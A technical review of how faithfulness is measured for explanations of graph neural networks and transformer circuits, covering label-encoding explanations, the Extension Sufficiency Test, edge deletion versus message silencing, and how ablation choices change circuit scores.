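The penalty weight affects results differently in the two fields. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied it in SMGNN, a self-explainable GNN that penalises total edge weight. Accuracy fell from at least 95% under weak penalties to 81% under the strongest. A transformer's parameters are fixed during a circuit search, so a strong penalty cannot damage the model in this way. In Bian and colleagues' experiments, a larger penalty weight instead produced circuits whose output was further from the model's. They used larger penalty weights to obtain smaller edge circuits, so a small circuit in their results need not be a subset of a larger one.

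Too weak a penalty can also make explanations inconsistent. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained self-explainable GNNs from different random seeds and found that their explanations disagreed. They attributed this to unnecessary edges left in by a weak penalty, and reduced the problem by averaging several explanations. Circuit researchers usually study one trained model, which removes the variation caused by retraining. However, IBCircuit still draws new noise on every run, and Bian and colleagues do not test whether repeated searches find the same heads.

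Two other criticisms concern the module that selects edges separately for each graph. When Tai, Liu and colleagues gave self-explainable GNNs their own explanation subgraphs as input, the edge scores changed. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2026) reports that the changes fall mostly on unimportant features. The choice of edges can also encode the label, and Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, prove that GSAT can reach the lowest possible error this way. IBCircuit has no such module, and its $\lambda$ values are the same for every prompt. A circuit method that predicted a separate mask for each prompt would be open to both criticisms.

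## Explanations that encode the answer

In a self-explainable GNN, the classifier receives only the part of the graph that a selector passes on. Suppose the selector computes the answer itself, then picks one part of the graph for "yes" and another for "no". The classifier can learn which part goes with which answer, so the predictions are correct even if neither part is relevant to the question. Such an explanation is called label-encoding because the choice of part conveys the answer, whatever that part contains. Azzolin and colleagues studied when self-explainable GNNs produce these explanations and which tests detect them.

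### Green for no, violet for yes

Their main example is a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains randomly connected red and blue nodes, and the GNN has to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both unconnected to the rest. Because they appear in every graph, they reveal nothing about the label. Yet the following selector $e$ and classifier $g$ are always right:

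$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green} & \text{if } \#\text{red} \ge \#\text{blue} \\ \text{violet} & \text{if } \#\text{blue} > \#\text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(\text{green}) = \text{no}, \quad g(\text{violet}) = \text{yes}$$

Given 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones, the selector counts them and passes only the violet node to the classifier, which outputs "yes". The user sees an accurate model and an explanation that contains none of the nodes the selector counted. Another GNN could swap the two colours and be just as accurate.

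Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of solution reaches the lowest possible expected loss for five self-explainable GNNs, including GSAT, GMT-lin and SMGNN. They assume that the graph fully determines its label and that every graph contains one node to stand for each class. They also assume that the selector picks at least one node and is hard, meaning it gives each node either the full score or the lowest score the method uses.

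Size penalties favour explanations that encode the answer. In GSAT with $r = 0.7$, selecting the violet node adds 0.36 to the penalty, while selecting all 30 blue nodes adds 10.7.

A second theorem drops the requirement that the same nodes appear in every graph. Uninformative subgraphs can encode the class if every graph contains one assigned to its class and none of these subgraphs is larger than the correct explanation. The loss is then no higher than with the correct explanation. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a solution.

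### What ordinary training produces

To find out how often this happens, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their usual losses. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and the theorems do not cover it. Besides RBGV, they used MNISTsp (handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches), MUTAG (molecules labelled by mutagenicity) and SST2P (short texts labelled by sentiment, each with one added comma and full stop). The last column gives the share of explanations that failed their new test, which checks whether the prediction can change while the explanation stays intact.

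| Dataset | GNN | Accuracy (%) | Explanations rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 |

DIR did not learn the other two tasks well enough for its results to be included. On MNISTsp, SMGNN's explanations highlighted patches of background, while GSAT's picked out the digit. On SST2P, DIR selected punctuation and filler words, and SMGNN selected emotional words.

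Azzolin and colleagues trained these models with their normal losses but changed some of their settings to favour small explanations. For SMGNN on MNISTsp, the weight on explanation size was 1, compared with 0.01 in the standard setup. DIR kept 1% of the nodes on RBGV instead of 50%. The 99.5% figure therefore comes from a model under strong pressure to select very little. But GSAT kept its standard settings, and more than half of its explanations still failed on RBGV and MUTAG.

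### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Fid+ and Fid− can both miss a label-encoding explanation. For example, when a graph's answer is "no" and its explanation is the green node, removing that node leaves the classifier without its code, so its output falls to 0.5 and the node looks necessary. Any test of necessity has this weakness, because the classifier does depend on the code. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which is a tie, so the selector picks green again, the answer is still "no", and the node looks sufficient too. Fid− does detect the problem when the explanation is the violet node, because the same tie changes the answer from "yes" to "no". A test that removes only edges detects neither case, because the answer depends on node counts, which removing edges doesn't change.

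Azzolin and colleagues compared metrics on a set of GNNs with explanations they knew to be wrong, such as a comma or full stop given as the reason for a sentiment prediction. They allowed up to 50 changes per graph for each metric. On RBGV, three of the older metrics rejected almost none of the explanations for some models. Fid− failed in the same way on SST2P, as did Fid+ on MUTAG.

Their alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph $G'$ that contains the explanation $R$ and lies within the original graph $G$:

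$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

where $d$ measures the change in the prediction. The test keeps the explanation, deletes some of the other nodes and edges, and runs both selector and classifier again. In the graph with 30 blue and 20 red nodes, deleting 15 blue ones changes the answer to "no" while the violet node stays in place. The explanation therefore fails.

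Trying every $G'$ is impossible, so each attempt keeps about half of the remaining nodes and then about half of the edges between them. Whenever an older metric rejected almost nothing, EST rejected roughly half of the bad explanations or more. For GSAT on RBGV, more attempts raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other metrics levelled off at about 17% or did not improve.

The sampling probably explains some of the misses. With 22 blue and 20 red nodes, a random half reverses the answer 44% of the time, so at least one of 50 attempts will almost certainly reverse it. With 60 blue and 20 red nodes, only about four attempts in a million would reverse it. An explanation may therefore pass because the graph's answer is hard to change by chance.

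A test could also score well by rejecting everything. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues used explanations that contained all the nodes of the more numerous colour. EST rejected about 1% of them, while a metric that replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected 76% to 93%.

EST can also raise false alarms, because a thinned-out graph may be out-of-distribution (OOD) and the GNN may change its answer for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to pass a misleading explanation. The test also cannot detect redundant content. GSAT got a perfect result on SST2P by selecting the entire text, which left nothing to delete.

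Another gap is that EST does not check that an explanation includes everything the model used, although it catches the worst cases of hindsight bias. In the star graph with four black edges and two blue ones, EST rejects an explanation with one black edge, because restoring the two blue edges reverses the answer. It also rejects two black edges, which passed both older tests. But it accepts three, because two blue edges can never match them, even though the GNN counted all six edges. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an exhaustive version of EST accepts every prime implicant, a smallest subgraph that fixes the prediction whatever else is present. They leave open whether prime implicants can themselves be misleading.

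### One pixel per digit

The same failure was known from models that select features of images or tables. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained the selector L2X to pick one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. A classifier given only that pixel identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position can indicate which digit the selector recognised, even though one pixel cannot show the digit's shape.

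They prove that the training objective rewards this encoding. The best joint solution selects at most one feature per example when the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with each selected feature. The problem remains when labels are uncertain, because different selections can stand for different probabilities.

A subtler version hides only part of the reasoning. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9; if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. Suppose a selector reveals $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never reveals $c$. On its own, $a = 1$ gives the label 1 a probability of

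$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

Someone who also knows that the selector chose to reveal $a$ can infer that $c = 1$, which raises the probability to 0.9. Unlike the violet node, the revealed value matters, but the explanation leaves out $c$, which determined which value mattered.

Puli and colleagues use this gap to define encoding. Let $E_v$ record whether the selector chose feature set $v$, and let $x_v$ be the values of those features. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once $x_v$ is known. In the example, $x_v$ alone gives 0.7, and adding $E_v$ gives 0.9.

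A selection can also leak the values of features it leaves out. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which the label is the sum of two coin flips. The selector reveals the first flip for (1, 1), the second for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). The classifier sees a different pattern in each case, so it can recover both flips even though the selector reveals only three of the eight values across the four cases. The paper proves that a selector avoids leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it reveals. Its method, SUWR, meets this condition by revealing features step by step and basing each choice only on those already revealed.

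### Attempts to detect the code

Jethani and colleagues proposed a check called EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate classifier. This classifier is trained on inputs with random features masked, so it never learns the selector's code. However, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) found two simple encoding schemes that still achieved the best possible scores.

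Puli and colleagues prove that the best explanation under EVAL-X cannot be encoding. This seems to contradict the finding above, but their proof is for log-likelihood, which requires the right probabilities, whereas Hsia and colleagues examined accuracy and AUROC, which do not. The proof also fails if a selector may reveal only one feature. In the coin example, the selector that hides $c$ scores higher than one that always reveals $c$, even though only the second is non-encoding. Puli and colleagues therefore developed another score, STRIPE-X, which ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

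Checks based on random masking do not suit RBGV. Azzolin and colleagues point out that removing nodes at random can change which colour is more common, so a classifier trained on the remaining nodes would receive contradictory labels.

The value that replaces a hidden feature can also carry a signal. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a model of a café's profits in which temperature determines which drinks matter. If the selector hides the temperature only on warm days and replaces it with zero, the classifier can learn that zero means "warm". *Hide&Seek* instead replaces hidden features with random draws from the data, which a classifier cannot easily distinguish from real values.

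### One circuit for every prompt

A code of this kind needs a selection that varies with the input and a classifier trained to interpret it. The usual transformer circuit has neither, since all prompts share one mask and the model's weights are fixed. Puli and colleagues note that a constant selection cannot be encoding, because $E_v$ never changes and so cannot depend on the label. They wrote about input features, but the same reasoning should apply to a model's edges. A shared mask cannot reveal which prompt the model received, so any difference in the circuit's answers across prompts has to come from the activations.

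Fixed weights probably give some protection even when the mask varies. In the IOI circuit, some heads direct the attention of the name movers, much as $c$ determines whether $a$ or $b$ matters. A jointly trained classifier could learn to work without these heads if it could infer from the selection which inputs matter. The name movers in GPT-2 Small can't adapt this way, so removing the heads that direct them should damage the output.

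### Circuits chosen with the answer known

This protection weakens if a researcher who already knows the answer looks for a separate circuit for each prompt. For example, a transformer that judges statements true or false might have one head that always adds 2 to the score for "true" and another that always adds 2 to the score for "false". In the full model they cancel out, and other heads determine the answer. A search could keep only the first head for true statements and only the second for false ones. Both circuits would give the right answer, although neither head responds to the statement. The two heads play the same role as the green and violet nodes, but here the search encodes the answer by choosing which head to keep, so the model doesn't need to be trained to do this.

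This works with zero ablation but not with resample ablation, which leaves a constant output unchanged. But resampling would not prevent a noisier version of the problem. Suppose restoring the clean values of 20 irrelevant heads shifts the known answer's score by 1 per head, each in a random direction. On any one prompt, about ten of the heads will happen to raise the score, and keeping those ten raises it by about 10. A mask shared by many prompts gains little from these heads because their effects average out.

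Similar leakage occurs in explanation methods that take a class as input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that if such a method is given the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better than the complete input does. In their hypothetical example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the explanation drops "denies" from "denies chest pain". Using the model's predicted class instead prevents this gain on average, but the explanation can still make that class look more certain than it is for a particular input. They propose matching the full set of predicted probabilities. For circuits, this favours KL divergence from the model over the logit difference for a known answer. KL divergence would not rule out the two constant heads, though, because keeping part of one head's contribution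 could match the model's probabilities as well.

A trained replacement can also play the role of the missing classifier. GraphMask trains its replacement messages together with its gates, so a gate function that can read the answer in an upper layer could drop an edge whose replacement pushes the output towards that answer. Some circuit researchers also train a replacement model, a second network that imitates parts of the original using units that are easier to interpret. If training rewarded this model for answering correctly from a small selection of units made separately for each prompt, the selection could come to encode the answer, as it did in L2X. Training the replacement only to reproduce the original activations would not reward this.

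### Masks that build a computation

Even when prompts share one mask, training it can assemble a computation that the model never performed, because deleting parts of a network is a way of programming it. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) demonstrated this with an untrained network whose random weights classified handwritten digits at chance, about 10%. Masking some of the weights and leaving the rest unchanged raised its accuracy to nearly 40%.

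Later masks did much better. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports masks that match the performance of a dense network. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes, for example, a subnetwork of a random 50-layer network that matched a smaller, trained 34-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) looks for such subnetworks in a single transformer layer, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) proves that they exist in attention layers and transformers.

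Cao, Sanh and Rush controlled for this in their work on Subnetwork Probing, *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They fitted masks to pretrained BERT, to a copy with random encoder weights but the original word embeddings, and to a fully random copy. Each time, they masked whole neurons and trained a classifier on top. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Task | Pretrained BERT | Random encoder | Fully random |
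|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

For parts of speech, the mask on the random encoder scored within six points of the mask on the pretrained model. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence of what the encoder learned. Much of the score may come from the word embeddings and the trained classifier, since the word alone often determines its part of speech. For grammatical dependencies, the gap is 33 points, which is much better evidence that the mask found something the encoder learned in pretraining.

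The subnetworks in pretrained BERT were also concentrated in particular layers, with the part-of-speech subnetwork lowest, whereas those in the random encoder were spread evenly. A circuit that is not clearly concentrated in particular layers might therefore deserve more suspicion, although a real mechanism could also span many layers.

Circuit methods leave less room for building a new computation. They usually keep heads and MLP blocks whole, aim to match the model's own output and do not train a classifier. But they still select from many components. The BERT probe had 55,296 neuron masks, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Specifying which 1,000 of those edges to keep takes about 6,400 bits, far more than the 200 bits, at most, needed to record the correct answers to 200 two-way questions.

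Testing on new prompts guards against memorised answers, but the search could still have built a new computation that generalises. The masked random networks, for example, classified images they had not seen during the search. A more direct control is to run the circuit search on a copy of the transformer with random weights, using the original model's outputs as the target. If the resulting circuits were nearly as faithful, high faithfulness would be weak evidence that the original circuit already existed in the trained model. This control differs from a statistical null test, which compares a circuit with random circuits in the same model.

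### Running the extension test on a circuit

EST could help detect such constructions. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ and a prompt $x$, the corresponding score would be

$$\mathrm{EST}(C, x) = \max_{C \subseteq C' \subseteq M} d\big(f_M(x),\, f_{C'}(x)\big)$$

where $f_{C'}$ is the output when the edges in $C'$ carry their normal messages and all others carry corrupted ones. A researcher would keep the circuit, restore a random selection of outside edges, run the model and repeat. The result could be the share of prompts on which some selection changes the preferred answer. If the method chooses a new circuit for every prompt, the researcher should also repeat that choice on each altered model, because EST reruns the selector.

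A circuit built by the search may work only while everything around it is ablated. An ordinary faithfulness test would not reveal this, and neither would running the full model, because the original mechanism produces the right answer there. Restoring half of that mechanism might change the answer by disrupting the built circuit without being enough to take over from it.

A genuine circuit could also fail this test. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 3, while outside it one head adds 4 to the lead and another subtracts 4, so the lead is 3 for both the circuit alone and the full model. Restoring only the head that subtracts makes the lead −1 and changes the answer. The two heads may be an irrelevant pair that always cancels, or the second may correct errors made by the first. The test cannot distinguish these cases, and if the heads always act together, restoring only one puts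 the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

A circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small leaves 31,491 edges outside it. If most of these have small effects, restoring random halves of them will give similar results each time, so varying the share restored or restoring whole heads would be better. A gradient-based search for the most damaging selection would be more powerful, but with so many edges to choose from, it might find a selection that breaks almost any circuit. Small transformers with known circuits, such as those in InterpBench, could be used to measure how often a correct circuit fails the test.

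The circuit studies described so far do not report this test. The closest result they report is a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. When researchers build larger circuits by adding edges from a fixed ranking, each circuit contains the smaller ones, so the curve tests one sequence of extensions. That sequence adds the highest-ranked edges first, and researchers usually average the results over prompts, whereas EST searches for the most damaging extension of each explanation.

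## What else changes when an edge is removed

A removal test compares a model's output with and without certain edges and attributes the difference to those edges. This can mislead if the removal also changes the strength of the remaining edges. That happens in many GNNs, because the weight of each message depends on a node's other neighbours. Transformers also contain steps that rescale whatever is left. Two researchers can therefore remove the same edges and measure the same output but get different scores, depending on whether they let the remaining edges change strength.

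### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

One way to remove an edge from a GNN is to delete it from the graph (structural deletion), so the GNN recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges. Another is to leave the edge in place and set its message to zero (message silencing), so every other message keeps its weight.

Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 3 and 6 from three neighbours. Each message has a coefficient of 1/3, so the node receives 4. If a researcher deletes the two edges that carry a 3, the remaining message's coefficient rises to 1 and the node receives 6. If the researcher silences those edges instead, the coefficient stays at 1/3 and the node receives 2. The two edges therefore appear to lower what the node receives when tested by deletion, and to raise it when tested by silencing.

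Both results are correct. Deletion shows what the node would receive if it had only one neighbour, and silencing shows what it would receive if it still had three but two of their messages were blocked. For a layer that sums weighted messages, Di Mauro and colleagues write the gap between the two at the first layer as

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{remaining}} \big(c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big)\, m_{uv}$$

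where $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, and the two coefficients are its weights before and after deletion. In the example, this is $(1 - 1/3) \times 6 = 4$. The gap comes entirely from the remaining message, since the removed ones add nothing in either case.

They prove that deletion and silencing always agree if every layer meets two conditions and the prediction depends only on the final node states. First, adding a message of zero must not change the aggregate, which is true of a sum but not of a mean. Second, a message's coefficient must not depend on which other edges are present. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because two violations can cancel out.

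Of the three common GNN designs tested, only GIN, which sums messages without weighting them, meets both conditions. GCN breaks the second condition because it divides each message by $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of the two endpoints. GATv2 also breaks it because its attention weights sum to 1 over a node's neighbours. On a small graph with untrained models, the largest gap in the output logit was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2.

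### Testing each ranking under both interventions

The choice between deleting and silencing an edge also arises during an explainer's search, when it weakens or removes edges. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore built two rankings of each graph's edges, both using integrated gradients with a gate on each edge that opens gradually from 0 to 1. The gate acts before the GNN computes its coefficients in the structural ranking, and on the message afterwards in the silencing ranking.

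They then tested each ranking both ways. They removed the top 10% to 50% of edges and measured the area under the curve of the change in the predicted class's logit. Let $F_{SM}$ be the area for the structural ranking tested by silencing, and define the other three areas similarly. The advantage of each ranking under its own intervention is

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}$$

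If $D = C_S + C_M$ is not zero, the comparison between the rankings depends on how the test removes edges. $D$ can be positive even if only one of the advantages is positive. With $C_S = 2$ and $C_M = -1$, for example, $D$ is 1, although the structural ranking has the larger area in both tests.

The experiment covered nine datasets and up to 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and design. In all nine GIN combinations, the two interventions agreed to within 0.00001 on the logit, as expected from the proof. This rules out a coding error as the source of the differences elsewhere. $D$ was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 usable GCN and GATv2 combinations. In nine of these 10, each ranking had the larger area when tested with its own intervention. In the tenth, which used GCN on a synthetic task about distance, the silencing ranking had the larger area in both tests.

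When Di Mauro and colleagues replaced the logit with the margin over the other classes, $D$ was positive in 9 combinations instead of 10. When they treated the two directions of a bond as one edge, it was positive in all 11.

The evidence is weaker for GNNExplainer. Each learned mask had the larger area under its own intervention in only four of the 11 combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, which could hide a real effect. In a separate check, training did not reliably converge even after 1,600 steps. The choice of test still mattered, since the two tests gave different scores in seven combinations when GNNExplainer's usual rankings were held fixed.

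The version of GNNExplainer in the widely used PyTorch Geometric library searches by silencing messages. If a researcher then computes Fid+ by deleting edges from the graph, the search and the test use different interventions. In GCN or GATv2, this mismatch may partly explain a poor score.

### How attention weights and normalisation respond

Attention in a transformer works much as it does in GATv2. A head's weights over earlier tokens come from a softmax, which makes them sum to 1. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values along some direction are 0, 2 and 4, its output along that direction is 1.0. Setting the first token's value to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. Blocking the head from attending to that token raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the output becomes 2.5.

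*WISH* (2026) derives the general rule that blocking tokens with a total weight of $A$ in this way multiplies every remaining weight by $1/(1-A)$, which is 2.5 here. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) also blocks attention before the softmax, so the same rescaling occurs.

Tokens with a large weight and a small value are not unusual, and researchers call them attention sinks. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the first and last tokens of a robot-control transformer's planned actions act as sinks. Blocking these tokens and zeroing their values each changed the robot's success rate by less than four percentage points. The two tokens together received only 5.4% of the attention given to action tokens, so blocking them would typically raise the other weights by no more than about 6%. The choice between blocking and zeroing should matter more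 for a true sink, whose weight is large.

Layer normalisation has a similar effect on the residual stream. It divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size, so removing one component's output changes the scale of all the others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, isolate this effect for a head whose output no other head or MLP block reads. If $S'$ is the factor after ablation, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, then

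$$\Delta \text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation removes that contribution. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. This drop is less than half of the head's original contribution, so the head looks less important than it was, even though no other component's output has changed.

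For one head in the last layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. They estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the compensation after a head is removed. The rest comes from later components that change their output.

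### What edge patching holds fixed

Edge patching changes the input to only one component, but that component normalises the sum of its incoming messages, so patching one message can still rescale the others. In this respect, edge patching is closer to deleting an edge in a GNN than to silencing the edge's message.

Removing an edge by replacing its message makes a head recompute its attention weights if the edge leads to the head's queries or keys, but leaves them unchanged if it leads to the values. *AtP* (2024) works out the case where a single key is replaced. That key's weight changes, and the other weights all scale by the same factor so that the total is still one.

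Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, holds more of the model fixed. To measure how one head affects a later component, they replace that head's output with its value on another prompt and freeze every other head at its original output. They recompute the MLP blocks and layer normalisation, record the input that reaches the later component, and run the model again with only that input changed. The measurement excludes influence that passes through other heads, but includes influence that passes through MLP blocks and any change of scale from layer normalisation.

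The strictest practice is to hold everything else fixed. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) computes its attribution scores with the normalisation, attention and MLP nonlinearities frozen at their values for the prompt. This is the closest practice to message silencing. The scores describe how signals pass through the model in that state, but they cannot show whether removing an edge would redirect a head's attention.

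### The choices behind the IOI circuit's 87%

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define a circuit ablation. The last column of the table shows what Wang and colleagues chose for the experiment in which the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

| Choice | Main options | Test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLP blocks, separate head inputs, neurons, features | Heads |
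| What to replace | A unit's whole output, single edges, or complete paths | Whole outputs |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another prompt's activation, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those outside the circuit's specified positions | Outside the specified positions |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set of units | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

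Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. They then varied three of the choices for the IOI circuit. Replacing edges instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of mean activations lowered it, though not by a statistically significant amount for edges. Ignoring the circuit's token positions, which meant ablating its complement at every token, also lowered the score.

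Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. The test that most closely matches this description gave a median score well above 100%, so the circuit must leave out parts of the model that weaken the preference for the right name.

The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave much higher scores for the same circuit.

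Scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that averages 87% can still perform poorly on many of them. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. The circuit was more faithful on prompts that mention the repeated name first, and its score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

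### A model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues show why testing on a model whose circuit is known doesn't settle which ablation is right. Their example is X-Proportion, one of the two compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". Only four of its parts matter: the input, one MLP block, one attention head and the output.

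The disputed edge runs directly from the input to the head. The head uses this edge only for token positions, which are the same in every prompt of the same length. The edge appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the positions with identical copies, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. Both results are right, and they give different circuits for the same model and prompts.

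Conmy and colleagues treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but mostly searched using resample ablation, which replaces activations with those from other prompts. This mismatch explains why their methods seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues scored the searches against the circuit needed under resample ablation, ACDC and edge-based versions of two other methods recovered it perfectly.

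The same applies to IOI. Mean ablation keeps the signal that a name should come next, so the circuit leaves out the mechanism that produces that signal. Zero ablation can reveal this mechanism. When two methods find different IOI circuits, each may be correct about a different task.

### Rescoring circuits with several ablations

Some later studies repeat their tests with a second type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) does the reverse and finds that faithfulness varies more under zero ablation. When it zero-ablated heads in Llama-3B, a comparison set called "Near-zero" was the most faithful on several languages, ahead of the circuit. Removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the wrong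 heads.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) carried out a more systematic audit in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Their prompts contain 200 letters, a mixture of Bs and Cs, and changing the proportion of Bs shifts Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. They looked for attention heads that carry this shift. One score measures how much of the shift disappears when they ablate the heads. Another measures how closely they reproduce the shift by giving the heads activations from prompts with the other proportion of Bs. A perfect score is 1 on each.

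They kept each set of heads fixed and rescored it under eight combinations of replacement values. Across four ways of ordering the letters, the lowest removal scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, and the lowest recovery scores from 0.57 to 0.84. The heads therefore mattered under every combination, but none of the four sets always met the target of 0.85 for removal. The eight combinations include only three ways of ablating the heads, and all the interventions replace whole heads at the last token, so the audit doesn't test edges or other token positions.

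Some methods are also less sensitive than others to what replaces a removed activation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backup heads that take over when other heads fail in the IOI task. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on whether the replacement was zero, a mean, a resampled activation or noise. The paper's own ranking stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 across the same replacements.

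*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that reports two kinds of faithfulness separately. To compute the patching score, it gives the edges outside the circuit their values from a corrupted prompt. To compute the ablation score, it replaces whole components outside the circuit with zeros or means. The table shows the paper's results for IOI on GPT-2 Small, with zeros as the replacement in the last column. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that takes a different path between the clean and corrupted states, and CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts.

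| Method | Prompts used in the search | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Clean and corrupted | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | Clean and corrupted | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | Clean and corrupted | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| ACDC | Clean and corrupted | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| IBCircuit | Clean only | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| CD-T | Clean only | 0.894 | 1.000 |

EAP-GP ties for first place when tested by patching but is second to last when tested by ablation. All four methods that search with corrupted prompts score higher when the test also uses them, and both methods that search without them score higher when the test uses zeros. This resembles the GNN result that rankings do best when tested with the intervention used to produce them, but the evidence is much weaker. It comes from one task and one random seed, IBCircuit searches with noise rather than zeros, and the two tests also differ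 in whether they replace edges or components.

Large circuits can show the same gap. On Llama-3.2-1B, an IOI circuit that kept 371 of 528 components scored 1.000 under patching and 0.346 under ablation. The most extreme case was a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model. It recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests under patching but scored −2.61 under zero ablation, so the isolated circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests. Cutting scores off at 0 would have hidden this reversal. Zero ablation may put a model into states that never occurred in training, so a low ablation score doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong.

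### What a faithfulness score has to state

Some of these choices follow from the claim a researcher wants to test. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described as a set of edges should be tested by replacing edges, and that one described at particular token positions should be tested at those positions. The replacement value does not follow from the claim in this way. It determines which task the circuit has to explain, so a researcher has to choose it to fit the question being asked and state that question.

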